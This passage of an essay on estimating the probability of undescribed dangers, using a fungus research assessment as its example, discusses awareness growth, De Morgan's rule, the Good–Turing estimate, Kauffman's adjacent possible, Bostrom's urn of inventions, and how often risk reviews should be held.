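| Most serious danger | Original figures | With a catch-all | Catch-all after the suggestion | Reverse Bayesianism | Ratios allowed to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 45% | 45% | 35% | 30% |
| Toxin | 30% | 27% | 27% | 21% | 20% |
| Infection | 20% | 18% | 18% | 14% | 20% |
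| Plant disease | | | 6% | 30% | 30% |
| Something nobody has described | | 10% | 4% | | |

Steele and Stefánsson considered a weaker rule, *Awareness Rigidity*, which says that the old probabilities should still hold on the supposition that the truth lies within the old list. The assessor's new figures break this rule too. If she sets plant disease aside, a toxin and an infection each get 29 percent, instead of the original 30 and 20. Steele and Stefánsson leave open whether breaking the rule can be rational when the new possibility lies outside the old list, but they think it can be when a new idea divides an old possibility. Suppose it occurs to her for the first time that a fungus might be unable to grow at body temperature. These fungi come from cold soil, so they probably can't, and infection becomes less likely. Awareness Rigidity would forbid this change, because she has only split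 possibilities already on her list. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that a reasoner need not hold any of her probabilities fixed when her awareness grows.

Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, suggests that the dispute has skipped a step. Before assigning probabilities, a reasoner has to work out how the old possibilities fit into the new list. For example, if the assessor had been thinking only of harm to people, her "none" would have included fungi that merely killed grass. The probability of plant disease should then come only from the 50 percent she gave to "none", leaving the probabilities of toxin and infection unchanged.

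These criticisms seem right, so when somebody suggests a new danger, an assessor has to look again at the reasons for every figure on her form. She can't just add a line and shrink the other figures.

### Counting the kinds seen once

None of these rules sets the size of the reserve. For guidance, Zabell turns to the problem of an explorer who records the animals in unfamiliar country. She may expect black crows but not a giant panda. She can't give a probability to each species she has never heard of, but she can have opinions about the pattern of her sightings, such as how many species she will see only once. If new species keep appearing, she should expect more.

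In 1838 the mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed a rule for such cases. If people knew of t kinds before they started and have since made N observations, the chance that the next observation is of a new kind is

1 / (N + t + 1).

Zabell shows that an urn of coloured balls produces exactly this chance. The urn starts with one ball of each known colour and a black ball, the "mutator". Someone who draws a coloured ball returns it with another of the same colour, but if she draws the mutator, she returns it with a ball of a new colour.

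Suppose that mycologists knew of three kinds of fungi (harmless, toxic and infectious) and have since published 200 findings about related fungi. De Morgan's rule puts the chance of a new kind at 1/204, or about 0.5 percent. But it would give the same figure whether those 200 findings had revealed one new kind of hazard or fifty. Zabell's more general version lets the mutator have more or less weight than the other balls, but somebody has to choose that weight.

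Alan Turing noticed during the Second World War that the number of kinds seen once, twice and so on is evidence about what remains unseen. He and I. J. Good worked on the problem at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). We can derive the resulting *Good–Turing estimate* by hiding one finding. Suppose, again with invented figures, that six kinds of hazard each appear exactly once among the 200 findings.

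1. Pick one of the 200 findings at random and hide it.
2. The hidden finding shows a kind of hazard missing from the other 199 only if it is one of the six.
3. The chance of this is 6/200, or 3 percent.
4. If the next finding comes from the same process as the others, it is in almost the same position relative to the 200 as the hidden one was to the 199. The chance that it reveals a new kind of hazard is therefore also about 3 percent.

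In general, the estimate is

(number of kinds seen once) / (number of items).

The Good-Turing estimate doesn't require knowing how many kinds of finding exist or how common each one is. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) uses a version that counts only the kinds of interest, so the assessor can also leave harmless findings unsorted.

Six is a small number, and by luck it could easily have been three or nine, which would have given an estimate of 1.5 or 4.5 percent. The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind. If the assessor decided that two of the six hazards were the same kind of allergy, only four kinds would have appeared once, and the estimate would fall to 2 percent even though the fungi were the same.

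### When the next finding is not like the others

The fourth step assumes that the next finding comes from the same process as the earlier ones, which is rarely true in research because scientists choose each experiment in light of the last. Suppose 150 of the 200 findings came from a survey of common fungi, which found one of the six hazards, and 50 came from a laboratory that studies unusual fungi, which found the other five. The estimate is then less than 1 percent for the survey and 10 percent for the laboratory. If the funder's programme will be in the laboratory, the overall figure of 3 percent is much too low. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* describes a way to use such differences, by estimating the chance that each of several sources will produce something new. Scientists looking for novelty do much the same when they move to the areas where surprises have been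 most frequent.

The assumption holds much better for the suggestions of an AI system. An assessor could ask the same model 200 times, with the same instructions, to name a danger in the programme. If six dangers each came up exactly once, there would be about a 3 percent chance that the next answer would name a new one. She could use this estimate to decide when to stop asking. But it covers only the dangers that the model would suggest, and the fungi may hold others. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) applies the same estimate to a language model's training data, using the items that appear once to estimate how much is missing from the data.

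Rare catastrophes are a worse problem. Suppose one finding in 10,000 reveals a way to cause a disaster. A record of 200 findings then has a 98 percent chance of containing no such finding, and it may look the same as a record from a harmless field. An error of one percentage point matters little when the true chance is 3 percent, but it is 100 times the true chance when that chance is 0.01 percent. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) reports that the Good–Turing estimate can remain inaccurate relative to the true chance, even with unlimited data. According to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), no other estimate can avoid this problem without assumptions about how common the different kinds of finding are.

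The estimate also doesn't distinguish new hazards by severity. Most of the 3 percent may be for minor harms such as rashes, and an assessor can't tell from the count how much is for hazards that could kill a million people.

### Whether anyone could list the possibilities

Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012), in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, make the stronger claim that there can be no law of motion for living things. They reason that in physics we can state in advance the *phase space*, the set of all the states a system could be in. For billiard balls on a table, this is every combination of positions and speeds. In evolution, they argue, this set keeps changing in ways that nobody can state beforehand.

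Stuart Kauffman, a theoretical biologist, often gives the example of the swim bladder, the gas-filled sac that many fish use to control their depth. He traces it to the lungs of earlier fish, and doubts that anyone studying those lungs could have listed all the functions they might evolve to serve. Once the swim bladder existed, a worm could live in it, which opened up further possibilities. *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013) calls such openings an "Adjacent Possible", a set of opportunities that allow further changes without causing them. The argument is about evolution, but it seems to apply to inventions too. For example, the people who bred the first guard dogs could hardly have listed detecting explosives at airports among the possible uses of a dog.

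A critic of Longo and colleagues can object that possibilities are easy to list if the list is long enough. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, there are about 10⁴⁴⁷⁷ strings of exactly 1,000 words, and a simple program could in principle print them all. Some would describe, in existing words, dangers that nobody has thought of. A logical inductor relies on a similar device when it fixes its language at the start. But the list is useless in practice because nobody could find the important entries among the nonsense. Longo and colleagues can also reply that a string of words is not yet a possibility that anyone has understood. This defence is reasonable, but it weakens their claim from "nobody can list the possibilities" to "nobody can pick out the ones that will matter".

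Another objection is that an assessor can estimate the probability of new kinds of hazard without listing them. The Good–Turing estimate does this, and dictionary editors can expect several hundred new words next year without knowing what they will be. If each discovery changes what can come next, the assessor has less reason to assume that future findings will resemble past ones. But people can measure whether the rate of surprises in a particular field is steady, and they may find a pattern even without a law of evolution.

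### Bostrom's urn

*None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet*, an Aeon article by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Matthew van der Merwe, compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones do some harm. A black ball, in a definition quoted in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, is an invention that "by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Nuclear weapons were a grey ball because they turned out to be hard to make. If anyone could have made one from glass, metal and an electric current, civilization might not have survived the discovery.

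Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at preventing their use. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he calls a technology that does this a black ball, and attributes the absence of one so far to luck rather than careful policy. That absence is also weak evidence of safety, for the same reason that the Earth's survival was weak evidence that RHIC was safe.

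The urn is a good way to explain why people should worry about a danger they can't describe, but it can mislead as a model of discovery because it suggests that the balls have their colours before anyone draws them. Bostrom's own examples suggest otherwise. He says the European inventions that made ocean crossings and distant conquest possible could count as a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia. Europeans mostly gained from the same inventions, so the colour depended on who had them and who could resist. A deadly virus might likewise be a black ball in a world without vaccines but a grey one in a world that can make them within weeks.

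The forecast depends on whether the chance of drawing a black ball stays constant. If it is 1 percent every decade, the chance of at least one in a thousand years is about 63 percent, and it approaches certainty over longer periods. If better defences halve the chance every decade, starting from 1 percent, the total never exceeds 2 percent. The urn analogy can't show which assumption is right. Bostrom partly allows for a falling chance by writing the exception into his hypothesis, but a reader who remembers only the urn may conclude that research must end in disaster unless it stops.

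Zabell's urn is closer to how research works, because each draw changes its contents. The chance of a new colour keeps falling as the urn fills, but so slowly that new colours never stop appearing.

### What an assessor can do with the remainder

An assessor can start by reserving some probability for undescribed dangers and reporting it separately from the probability of the dangers she has named. If she combines the two in one figure, the funder can't tell how much of it rests on evidence about specific dangers. The reserved probability also has to differ between programmes to help a funder choose between them.

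She has some evidence for making it larger or smaller. She can ask how many people have worked in the field, for how long, and whether they were looking for hazards, and how often new kinds of hazard still turn up. She can also ask whether an upper limit covers some of the unknown, as it might for a small amount of a substance that can't copy itself but not for a fungus that spreads by spores.

The reserve will go out of date as the research proceeds, so officials should decide in advance when to look at it again. The Good–Turing estimate can help them choose the interval. If each finding has a 3 percent chance of revealing a new kind of hazard, the chance that at least one appears in the next nine findings is

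1 − 0.97⁹ ≈ 24%.

Officials who want at most about a one-in-four chance of missing a new hazard between reviews should therefore meet after every nine findings. They should also set a date for the next meeting, because a laboratory that finds nothing for two years may still learn something important from work done elsewhere. If somebody suggests a new danger sooner, officials should meet without waiting for the ninth finding or the set date.

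Reviews can fail when the danger appears suddenly, as Wiles's solution did, or when the laboratory publishes before a review. Officials can reduce this risk by holding reviews before irreversible steps. For example, they might let the mycologists grow the mountain fungi in sealed dishes, but require a test on wheat seedlings and another review before any spores go to another laboratory.
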